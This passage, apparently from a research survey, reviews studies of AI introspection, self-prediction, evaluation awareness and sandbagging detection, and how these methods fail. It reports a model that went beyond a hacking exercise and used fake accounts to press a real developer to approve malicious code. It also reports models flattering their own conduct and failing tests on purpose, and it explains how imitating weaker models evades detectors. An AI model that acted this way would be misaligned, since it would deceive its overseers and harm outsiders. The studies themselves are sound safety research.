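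Other researchers have since found the effect in models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Neither falsely reported an injection in the trials without one (30 and 50 respectively). At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of the trials with usable answers and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer.

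A model that had some access to the content of an injected pattern should make near misses, such as "ship" for "ocean". Instead, 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They attribute the right answers to the injected pattern making a model more likely to say the word in any case. Correct naming dropped sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

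Some of the reports of an injection were also unreliable. At many layers, the models said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at one setting that avoided this problem, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injection, so some genuine signal remains.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the signal is specific to a model's internal states. They added trials where the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt and an injection, the models could not tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues infer that the models may be responding to anything unusual.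 They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large, which could be accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that puts more weight on detection. The pattern for "dust" might make a model say "dust", but it has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection, so a model that reports an injection has done more than blurt out the concept. The two positions are compatible. An impostor with access only to the text could not detect an oddity in its own activations, but detecting one would not enable a model to tell us which of its states is odd, or in what way.

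The reports also depend on what the model has learned about introspection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document in favour of introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while similar information helped a Qwen model. In an experiment cited in the same paper, researchers disabled the part of a model's activations associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training may therefore partly explain a low success rate, by making a model reluctant to claim an inner life, or a high rate of reports, by making it ready to claim one.

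Whether models have privileged access to their own states is still an open question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), one of the most recent studies, says that its results are not evidence for or against it in models without special training. Even a perfect success rate in these experiments would not show that a model's reports of feelings are accurate. Researchers can check a report of "dust" because they put that pattern into the model. To check a report of anxiety in the same way, they would have to know which activations, if any, amount to feeling anxious.

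### Stated values and conduct

Claims about values are easier to check, because values should affect what a model does. Han and colleagues compared twelve models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model changes its moral judgement to agree with a user. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in humans, about what chance would produce. Instructing a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had no measurable effect on how readily it gave in to users.

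Human findings are a rather demanding standard, because a model's answers could predict its conduct consistently but in a different way from a human's. The 24% of links that were significant is also more than the 5% expected by chance, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time. But someone who knew only what these traits predict in humans would have learned little from most of the models' answers.

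Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoided this problem by directly asking models to predict their own conduct. They used nine evaluations that measure behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and abandoning correct answers. Twelve entries from six developers, including current leading models, estimated how often they would behave in these ways under different conditions. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with what the models did.

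| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

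A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. The last three rows, like Binder's second model, show how well behaviour can be predicted without the model's account of itself, and in this study those predictions were better than the ones based on that account. Models seem to describe how AI assistants generally behave, which they could have learned from text. Asking models about themselves did make their answers more flattering, as they gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. One of them, Llama 70B, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it did.

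Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Ignorance is the simpler explanation for most of the results, because a model that knew its own behaviour well but was misreporting it to look better could have understated every rate and still ranked the situations correctly. They also cite studies in which models' stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings, so the accounts are sometimes informative. Training a model on its own record improved its predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

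### When a model recognises the test

Comparing what respondents say with what they do works only if the observed behaviour is typical. A parent in a custody dispute may behave well while the psychologist is in the room. A model may likewise behave better when its input looks like an evaluation, and it is well placed to recognise one because its training text includes published evaluations and papers about how researchers construct them. The model is then like a respondent who has been warned that checks exist.

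Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, the examiner will observe a rate of 10%. If it recognises 80% of them, she will observe 2%. She would also observe 2% if the developer had reduced the model's misbehaviour in real situations to 2% and it recognised no tests.

Evaluators faced this ambiguity in 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's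 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

More realistic tests would help settle such disputes, but they carry risks. The internet access that made AISI's exercise realistic also let the model affect outsiders, and AISI no longer provides it by default. A closed network is safer, but the model may recognise it as a test more easily.

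How often current models recognise evaluations is uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Blandfort and Pawar similarly note that some of the leading models in their study hardly misbehaved in certain evaluations, which might have been their normal conduct or might have been because they detected the test.

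METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or on evidence that training had given the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

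This is a reasonable way to treat an informed respondent. A model can learn from text how a well-meaning assistant describes its values and behaves under observation, but reading about a difficult task does not by itself enable the model to do it, as with the patient who wants to keep his driving licence. The argument holds only if the tests measured the model's best performance, and a model that can do a task may also be able to fail it on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

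## Can an AI model's answers show whether it fails on purpose?

A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or may be withholding it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and plans to release it with light safeguards if it scores low. If the model scores low but could have scored high, the test gives the developer false reassurance. An examiner who has only the model's answers must use them to determine whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or sandbagging.

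A researcher testing whether an AI model fails on purpose has an easier job than a psychologist examining an accident claimant, in two ways. The researcher can ask thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so the model cannot see its earlier answers. Unlike tests for AI feelings, this test also has a genuine comparison group, because many small models really cannot do advanced physics and the researcher can study how they fail.

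Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform, so the researchers know which models are feigning, as they would in a simulation study with human volunteers. But a model that underperformed on purpose without such instruction or training might do it differently.

### Scores below chance

The test that catches some people who feign amnesia, a score too low for guessing, also works on models, but the chance score takes a little more care. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often have four or ten options, and the right answer may fall on some letters more often than on others. Let *p* be the share of questions whose right answer is a given letter, and *q* the share of questions on which the model picks that letter. If the model chooses without regard to the truth, it picks the letter and is right with probability *p* × *q*.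 Adding up the letters gives

expected score = p(A)q(A) + p(B)q(B) + p(C)q(C) + …

The *q* values add up to 1, so the expected score is a weighted average of the *p* values and lies between the frequencies of the least common and most common letters in the answer key. If the right answer is A on 30% of questions, B on 26%, C on 24% and D on 20%, a model that always answers D scores 20%, one that always answers A scores 30%, and any mixture falls in between.

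*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the lower limit the answer-key floor. If a model scores clearly below it, the model's answers must depend on what the right answers are. A small gap isn't enough, because the formula gives an average and a guesser can score somewhat lower through bad luck.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models told to underperform would score below chance. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered graduate-level questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so the chance score was about 10%. A short test would be useless with this many options, because a guesser would get every question wrong on a twenty-question test 12% of the time. Cacioli asked 500 questions in each subject, enough for a score of about 6% to count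 as below chance even after correcting for testing twelve combinations of model and subject.

None of the twelve scores fell below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, by Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89% of questions. Llama followed it, and its economics score, for example, fell from 49% to 30%.

Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, could avoid right answers, but a general request to underperform did not make them do so. They needed a more specific instruction. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in economics and psychology. Llama's score did not fall below 10% under any instruction.

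Larger models have since scored far below the floor. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to get a specified percentage of 250 four-option questions right. The floor was 23.7%.

| Requested score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | Not tested |

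A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250. A guesser would average 59, and the chance of a guesser getting three or fewer right is far below one in a trillion. Claude's 22.4% is well within the range expected from guessing.

Neither model came close to the intermediate scores it was asked for. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the models could not keep count of their right answers. To score 40%, a model needed a 40% chance of getting each question right. Instead, the models mostly answered correctly when asked for a high score and incorrectly when asked for a low one. Models have similar trouble sampling from a distribution they can describe.

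### What such a score proves

When a model scores below the floor, its answers are systematically wrong, usually because it knew the right ones and avoided them. The one other possibility is that the questions play on popular misconceptions that the model sincerely believes. Misconceptions cannot explain the scores of 1.2%, because the same models got about 97% right when nobody asked them to fail, and even the smallest model that Gan and colleagues used to measure the questions' difficulty got about half right.

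A model can know the right answer and give a wrong one without intending to deceive. Claude and Gemini gave wrong answers because the researchers asked for them. A model might also misread the task and name the option it would rule out, using its knowledge without trying to do badly. An examiner cannot tell from the score alone whether the model misread the task, followed a developer's instruction or pursued an aim of its own. The same uncertainty about intent applies to people who score below chance.

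A careful model can easily avoid scoring below chance, and it has little reason to score that low because 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring enough. When Gan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to play a beginner in the subject, it scored 32% and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters. As with people, a score that isn't below chance is very little evidence of whether the model failed on purpose.

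### Crowding onto a few letters

In Cacioli's pilot, Llama used all ten answer letters about equally often when it answered honestly, but chose E or F on 58% of questions when told to underperform. This explains why its score could not fall below chance, since a preference for certain letters can pull the score towards the answer-key floor but not below it. On physics questions whose right answer was E, Llama did 33 percentage points better when told to underperform.

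But the options always appeared in the same order, so the model may have chosen E and F because of something about the options listed there. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this with the same three models and 2,000 questions. Each model answered every question honestly and under the instruction to underperform. It did both with the options in their original order, and again after Cacioli had moved every option the same number of places along the list so that each letter stood for a different option.

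Llama was again the only model to comply to any extent. Its score fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while the others lost less than three points. Cacioli measured the crowding by normalised entropy:

H = −[q(A) log q(A) + q(B) log q(B) + … + q(J) log q(J)] ÷ log 10

The entropy (H) of a model's answers is 1 if it uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. Llama's entropy was 0.97 when it answered honestly. When it underperformed, it answered E half the time, and its entropy was 0.68.

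Moving the options hardly changed how often Llama chose each letter. It chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and on 49.9% after the move. The total variation distance between its letter frequencies in the two orders was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between its honest and underperforming answers. After the move, it scored 72% on questions whose right answer was E and 4% on those whose right answer was A.

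The main test, which Cacioli had chosen in advance, was less clear. If Llama was following letters, more than half of its answers should have kept the same letter after the move. Only 37.3% did. Another 19.7% followed the option to its new letter, and the remaining 43.0% did neither. Under the rules Cacioli registered before collecting the data, this result was ambiguous. A repeat with some randomness in the model's choices was no clearer, with 18.1% of answers keeping the same letter and 17.2% keeping the same option.

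Cacioli argues that the 50% threshold was too high, because the change in wording at each letter affects which questions Llama answers with E even if its overall preference stays the same. A rough calculation supports this. If Llama had picked a letter at random for each answer, with the frequencies it showed, its two answers would have agreed about 31% of the time. The observed 37% fits a strong preference, though not a fixed rule. Llama scored 72% on the questions whose right answer was E, while letter preference alone would have produced about 50%, so it was still responding to the content.

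An examiner could measure the entropy of a model's answers with few resources and without access to its internals, but it is unclear how often she would wrongly accuse an honest model of failing on purpose. Cacioli does not know whether other stressful prompts also make models concentrate their answers on a few letters, and only one model showed the effect strongly. Phi's preference for J in the pilot did not recur in the follow-up.

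Cacioli also expects that more capable models may leave no such trace. Llama-3-8B appears to have taken the shortcut of choosing a letter instead of working out a convincing wrong answer. A model that chose its wrong answers by their content should not favour E. GPT-5.6's answers were evenly spread when it played a beginner, which fits this expectation.

### Imitating a weaker model

An examiner who looks only at the score or the answer letters may miss a model that fails on purpose. Gan and colleagues therefore judged how convincing a deliberate failure was by comparing it with a real weaker model on three criteria. The score should reach the intended level. The difficulty profile should match the weaker model's, with hard questions missed before easy ones. The error pattern should also match on questions that the original model could answer, because mistakes there reflect ability it is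 withholding.

To apply the second criterion, they needed to know how hard each question was. They assembled 1,985 questions in mathematics, programming, multiple-choice reasoning and tool use, and collected answers from six models, each run at two temperatures. They then fitted a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human tests:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

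Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit more able succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit less able succeeds 27% of the time. Twelve sets of answers are few for estimating these values, so the researchers used the results only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard.

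They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate the answers of a smaller related model, Qwen3-1.7B. They could make the imitation stronger or weaker to aim for a particular score. They could not control the score this way with instructions, a higher temperature or random changes to the model's parameters. When told to score 40%, the 4B model still scored about 90%.

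On multiple-choice reasoning, the imitation missed its target score by only 1.9 percentage points on average, although this figure comes from just two targets, 80% and 60% of the original score. Its difficulty profile was less convincing.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Weakened 4B model | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
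| Real smaller model | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The weakened model had almost the same overall score as the smaller one, but it solved far more of the hard questions and fewer of the easy ones. (The overall scores include questions whose difficulty the researchers could not estimate.) Human feigners produce a similar performance curve when they fail easy and hard items at about the same rate.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. Two of the twelve sets of answers they used came from the smaller model, so any question it failed was rated harder, which lowered its score on "hard" questions. They did not use the weakened model's answers to measure difficulty. Estimating difficulty from other models would be fairer and would probably shrink the difference between 41% and 15%, but the difference is large enough that some of it would likely remain.

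The weakened model also concentrated its mistakes on one letter. At the matched score, its most frequent letter had a 46% share, compared with 27% for the smaller model. As the researchers pushed the score lower, the share rose to 97%, and the model scored 23.7% because it answered D almost every time. Two Llama models did the same with A. As in Cacioli's follow-up, the preference was for the letter rather than the content. One weakened version still answered D on two-thirds of the questions after the researchers shuffled the options.

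At the matched score, this difference is smaller than the 97% suggests. The total variation distance between the two models' letter frequencies was about 0.2, so an examiner could learn almost nothing from a single answer. Over several hundred answers, however, she could easily distinguish a letter frequency of 46% from one of 27%. The models that answered normally never gave any letter more than 30% of the time, so she would not need to know which smaller model to compare against.

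### Where the imitation succeeded

On tool use, the weakened model resembled the smaller one much more closely. These tasks require a model to name a software function and supply its inputs in a fixed format, so there is no answer letter it can default to. After training, the weakened model's score was 7 points off the target, but it failed hard tasks before easy ones, as the smaller model did, and made the same kinds of mistakes. Among its faulty inputs, 95% were wrong values and 5% were missing, compared with 89% and 11% for the smaller model. The two models' error distributions differed by 0.09 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

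This result matters because many tests of dangerous abilities require a model to use tools instead of choosing from a list. One example is the hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5. But the result comes from one family of models. Gan and colleagues tried to repeat it with Llama, and the attempt was inconclusive because the smaller Llama model could hardly use tools.

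The two models' mistakes on reasoning questions also fell into much the same categories. Two annotators labelled 740 answers by type of error, such as a slip in calculation or a misunderstanding of the question, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 95.5% of the labels. On reasoning questions, 40% of the weakened model's errors were in method and 42% in comprehension, compared with 41% and 40% for the smaller model.

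The paper argues that the categories can detect unnatural failure, because a deliberately sabotaged model differed from the smaller one by 0.21 on the same scale from 0 to 1. That figure covers both reasoning and tool use. On reasoning alone, the difference was only 0.02. The categories may therefore be too coarse to reveal much about reasoning errors, and the close match on reasoning is weaker evidence of a convincing imitation than it appears.

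The letter count did separate the models, but Gan and colleagues found that this signature weakens against an adversary who knows the examiner will look for it, much as symptom scales become weaker when respondents are coached to avoid detection.

Imitation on one test did not carry over to others. A setting that produced 60% of the normal score on the researchers' reasoning questions missed that level by an average of 14 points on two public benchmarks. An examiner might therefore give a suspect model several benchmarks and check whether any real weaker model has the same combination of scores. An adversary could adjust the imitation for each benchmark separately, provided it knew which ones the examiner would use.

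### Improbable patterns of right and wrong answers

Gan and colleagues compared average scores on easy, medium and hard questions. An examiner can also use item response theory to calculate how probable a model's whole pattern of answers is. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of answering each of two easy questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of two hard ones. The probability that it gets both easy questions right and both hard ones wrong is 66%. The probability of the reverse is 0.01%, although both patterns score two out of four.

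Person-fit statistics measure how unusual a respondent's pattern of answers is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried one on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This is closer to faking good than to faking inability, because the models were meant to appear safer than they normally are. Some models received the instruction for all 196 requests. For others, it applied only to the type of request they usually handled worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared.

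The researchers set the cutoff to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. It then flagged at least 80% of the models that had become selectively cautious, but it can miss those that have become more cautious about everything, because their answers follow much the same pattern as those of naturally cautious models. In terms of the five levels of knowledge, a model that is more cautious throughout comes close to matching the joint distribution, even if it has no information about the statistic.

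Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose catching uniform caution by comparing a model's result with an earlier estimate for the same model, much as a psychologist might compare a claimant's test results with his school records. This works only if the earlier estimate was based on honest answers. New models, which developers most need to test before release, have no earlier estimate to compare against.

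The experiment did not measure how well the method detects feigned inability, but the same weakness should apply. A model that answered every question as if its ability θ were lower would produce a pattern of answers that looked genuine. A model that withheld only its knowledge of dangerous chemistry, for example, would be easier to catch, provided the test also contained enough questions on other subjects to establish what it could do.

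### Asking the same question in different words

A consistency test compares a model with itself, so the examiner does not need to know how weaker models answer. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues propose one called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³, in *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026). The examiner asks the same question in several wordings and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between the embeddings. The method does not need examples of sandbagging to learn from.

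The reasoning is much the same as for the synesthesia retest. A model that lacks an ability should fail in the same way each time, because its limitations are stable. A capable model that feigns incompetence has to produce a fake failure each time it gets the question, and these failures may be inconsistent. The researchers tested C³ on models instructed to sandbag and on models trained to sandbag, and it gave a usable signal where other methods based on answers failed.

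*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), by the same group, reports that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging, missing about a third, and flagged 5% of honest cases. If one model in five were sandbagging, either result would be useful evidence, since a positive would raise the probability of sandbagging from 20% to 77% and a negative would lower it to 8%.

The same paper shows that such figures can easily mislead. The researchers also tested detectors trained on examples to recognise deceptive text. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart rather than to recognise deception. Another method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious an answer looks, tended to give higher ratings to wrong answers. An examiner who used it would probably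 accuse models that were simply weak.

C³ may have a similar problem. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses the same name, Cross-Contextual Consistency, for a different measure: how much a model's answers change when a neutral sentence on the same topic is put before the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam tested 16 models on six benchmarks, without asking any of them to underperform, and found that answers that changed more were more likely to be wrong. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.92 on arithmetic problems and 0.82 on short factual questions, but only 0.60 on high-school statistics.

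If wrong answers are less stable even when a model is doing its best, inconsistency may be a sign of ignorance as well as feigning. This conflicts with the idea that genuine confusion is consistent, but both can be true if feigned failure varies even more than real failure, or if a weak model gives unstable answers to some questions and repeats the same mistake on others. To find out, researchers would have to compare sandbagging models with weaker models that score the same on the same questions. Lin and colleagues advise future studies to control for whether answers are correct. No one has yet made this comparison, so the false-positive rate may be higher than 5% for weak models, which are the ones an examiner most needs to clear.

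Staying consistent may also be easier for a model than for a human feigner, who has to remember his earlier answers. A model that follows a stable rule for when to fail can give the same wrong answer in every conversation without remembering anything. C³ catches models whose rule is sensitive to how a question is worded, and it may have succeeded so far partly because the tested models chose their mistakes crudely.

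A model could get such a rule by imitating a real weaker model. The weaker model's mistakes already vary believably with question difficulty and are as consistent as real ignorance makes them, so a close imitation would share both traits. The same would be true of the accident claimant if he answered every question as his depressed sister does. Gan and colleagues achieved close imitation only in part, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the tests that relied on models' answers failed against models trained to imitate weaker ones.

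## Does access to a model's internals give evidence that its answers cannot?

A model that imitates a weaker one may leave nothing suspicious in its answers, but an examiner who has a copy of the model can study its internals. She can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. She can also change its weights (parameters), at random or by further training, and see whether its score rises. Psychologists record sweating and brain activity for a similar reason, because a feigner may control his words better than his body. The comparison holds only if a model's internals are harder to shape by training than its answers are.

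### The auditing game

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested these methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A "blue team" of about the same size had to work out which ones did, and on which tests. It received the models themselves, their test results and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew to be honest.

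The red team's sandbaggers were password-locked models, a design introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Such a model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers need the password to prove that the model is sandbagging and has not lost the ability in training.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and use probes, classifiers that work on a model's activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model.

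| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with harmless quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with harmless quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team was probably less certain than the table suggests. One team's verdicts on five models can't establish a detection rate, but the game is more informative about why the methods failed.

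Cedar made the kinds of mistakes a real weaker model makes, and neither people nor AI agents found anything suspicious in its answers. But they found plenty to suspect in the honest models. One agent took Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a sign that it was deliberately aiming for 50%. The blue team expected more of Yew because it looked large, so they were suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, which is normal for a small model. Clinicians made a similar mistake in the experiment with actors once they knew some of their patients were simulators.

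The blue team also looked for prompts that raised a model's score unexpectedly. Prompts that seemed irrelevant raised some honest models' scores, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

### Recovering hidden ability by training

Training was the blue team's most successful method. The team trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then gave it the whole test again. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. One worked solution is too little to teach a model much about hacking, so a gain of this size suggests that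 Oak already had most of the ability.

However, the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so training raised the score by more than sandbagging had lowered it.

Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the small trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A model often scores below its best, for instance because it formats its answers badly, and an example can correct this. One test was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

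The blue team probably added to the problem by measuring improvement with the highest score a model reached at any point in training. Suppose a model's true score on a 100-question test is 50%. Its measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest of ten independent measurements will average about 8 points above the true score, even if training has changed nothing. Repeated measurements on the same questions would vary less, but the highest would still be biased upward.

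False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. The paper therefore recommends training models on examples from a test of dangerous abilities before relying on their scores. This gives a better estimate of ability, whether the model was sandbagging or misunderstood the format. But it doesn't show whether the model failed on purpose, which a developer would want to know before trusting it with other work.

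The training also has to cover the conditions under which the model underperforms. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other subjects did not raise its hacking score.

Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail maths problems only when a marker in the prompt indicated an external audit. Further training on 50 correct solutions without the marker didn't restore accuracy on marked problems, and one model's fell from 4% to 1%. In a smaller test with another model, adding the marker to the training examples raised accuracy on marked problems from 4% to 24%. The auditing game was easier in this respect because its sandbaggers underperformed by default, so ordinary examples covered the relevant conditions. An examiner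 who doesn't know what triggers the underperformance can't be sure that her examples include the trigger.

For some tasks, such as open-ended research, developers may not have a correct solution to train on. The auditing-game researchers also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own aims. Such a model might perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere.

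### Random noise in the weights

Noise injection, which dates from 2024, doesn't require correct solutions for training, although the examiner still has to be able to mark the answers. She adds small random numbers to the model's weights and repeats the test at several noise levels. The noise should lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the ability itself, so the score may rise. The usual measure is

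improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

After the auditing game, the researchers tried a version of the noise test on the same models. The ratio of the score with noise to the score without it averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. A score of 40% would rise to about 44% if the model was sandbagging and 42% if it was not. If the ratios follow bell curves, their spread implies an AUC of about 0.66, which is too low to support an accusation. Noise had worked much better on models that were merely instructed to underperform, typically doubling their scores.

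*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports a similar contrast for noise added to activations instead of weights. The noise helped considerably when a model had been told to do arithmetic badly and answered without working through the problem. It did not improve a password-locked maths model's performance when the model always output its most probable next word. When the output was chosen with some randomness, even the best of 100 random disturbances helped only a little.

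The method also assumes that noise seldom improves an honest model, which may be wrong for large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several ordinary models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a greater share of the changes raised the score on a given task. A change that improved one task tended to hurt others, and some of the gains came from better formatting.

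The more changes an examiner tries, the more likely she is to find one that improves even an honest model. If 5% of random changes noticeably improve an honest model, she has a 23% chance of finding at least one improvement in five attempts, and will almost always find one in a hundred. She could try the same number of changes on honest models of the same size and compare the results, but she would need to know that those models were honest.

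A model might also notice the test. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences and disturbed their activations on one of the sentences. At suitable strengths, all eight identified the disturbed sentence at least 80% of the time, and most did so perfectly. They could do this even when the disturbance was weak enough that they could still answer simple questions about the sentences. Noise in the weights may be harder to notice, because it would affect the whole conversation and leave no undisturbed sentence for comparison. A model that did notice it would still have to keep underperforming while the noise disrupted its calculations in order to evade the test.

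### What a probe detects

To build a simple probe, researchers record the activations *h* at one layer while a model processes examples that they have labelled honest or deceptive. They then choose the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the labels in

P(deceptive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where *w·h* means multiplying each activation by its own coefficient and adding up the results. Applied to a new answer, the formula gives a probability that the answer is deceptive.

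Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase of the auditing game. Their scores were higher for Cedar than for the trusted model on most tests, and higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. This distrust had some basis, since Baobab's harmless quirks triggered the probes, and later analysis found that the probes could not be used to determine whether Oak was sandbagging.

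Soopal and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that a probe can detect the effects of further training instead of sandbagging. One of their sandbagging models solved 50.5% of maths problems without the audit marker and 2% with it. A probe distinguished this model from the original perfectly (AUC 1.000), but it also flagged 99% of examples from models that had received similar further training and did not sandbag. Developers give further training to almost every model they release. Feigning scales can mislead in the same way when researchers validate them against healthy people instead of patients.

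To remedy this, Soopal and colleagues trained a matched control, a harmless model given the same questions as the sandbagging one but with correct answers throughout. They then trained a new probe to tell the two models apart, which it did perfectly, with at most 1.5% false positives. Next, they retrained both models with different random seeds, which should make no important difference. On three new pairs, the probe's AUC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. In two of the three, it usually rated the harmless model as more suspicious.

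Training a probe on several pairs at once helped only a little. Soopal and colleagues had decided in advance that a useful probe should reach an AUC of at least 0.9, with no more than 10% false positives, on at least four of five training runs it had not seen. The probe met both thresholds on one of the five runs, or on two when its training included three kinds of harmless model. One of the five runs had not produced a working sandbagger, so failing there would not count against the probe, but it failed on at least two of the other four. These were small models that sandbagged on one kind of problem, and larger models might give more consistent results.

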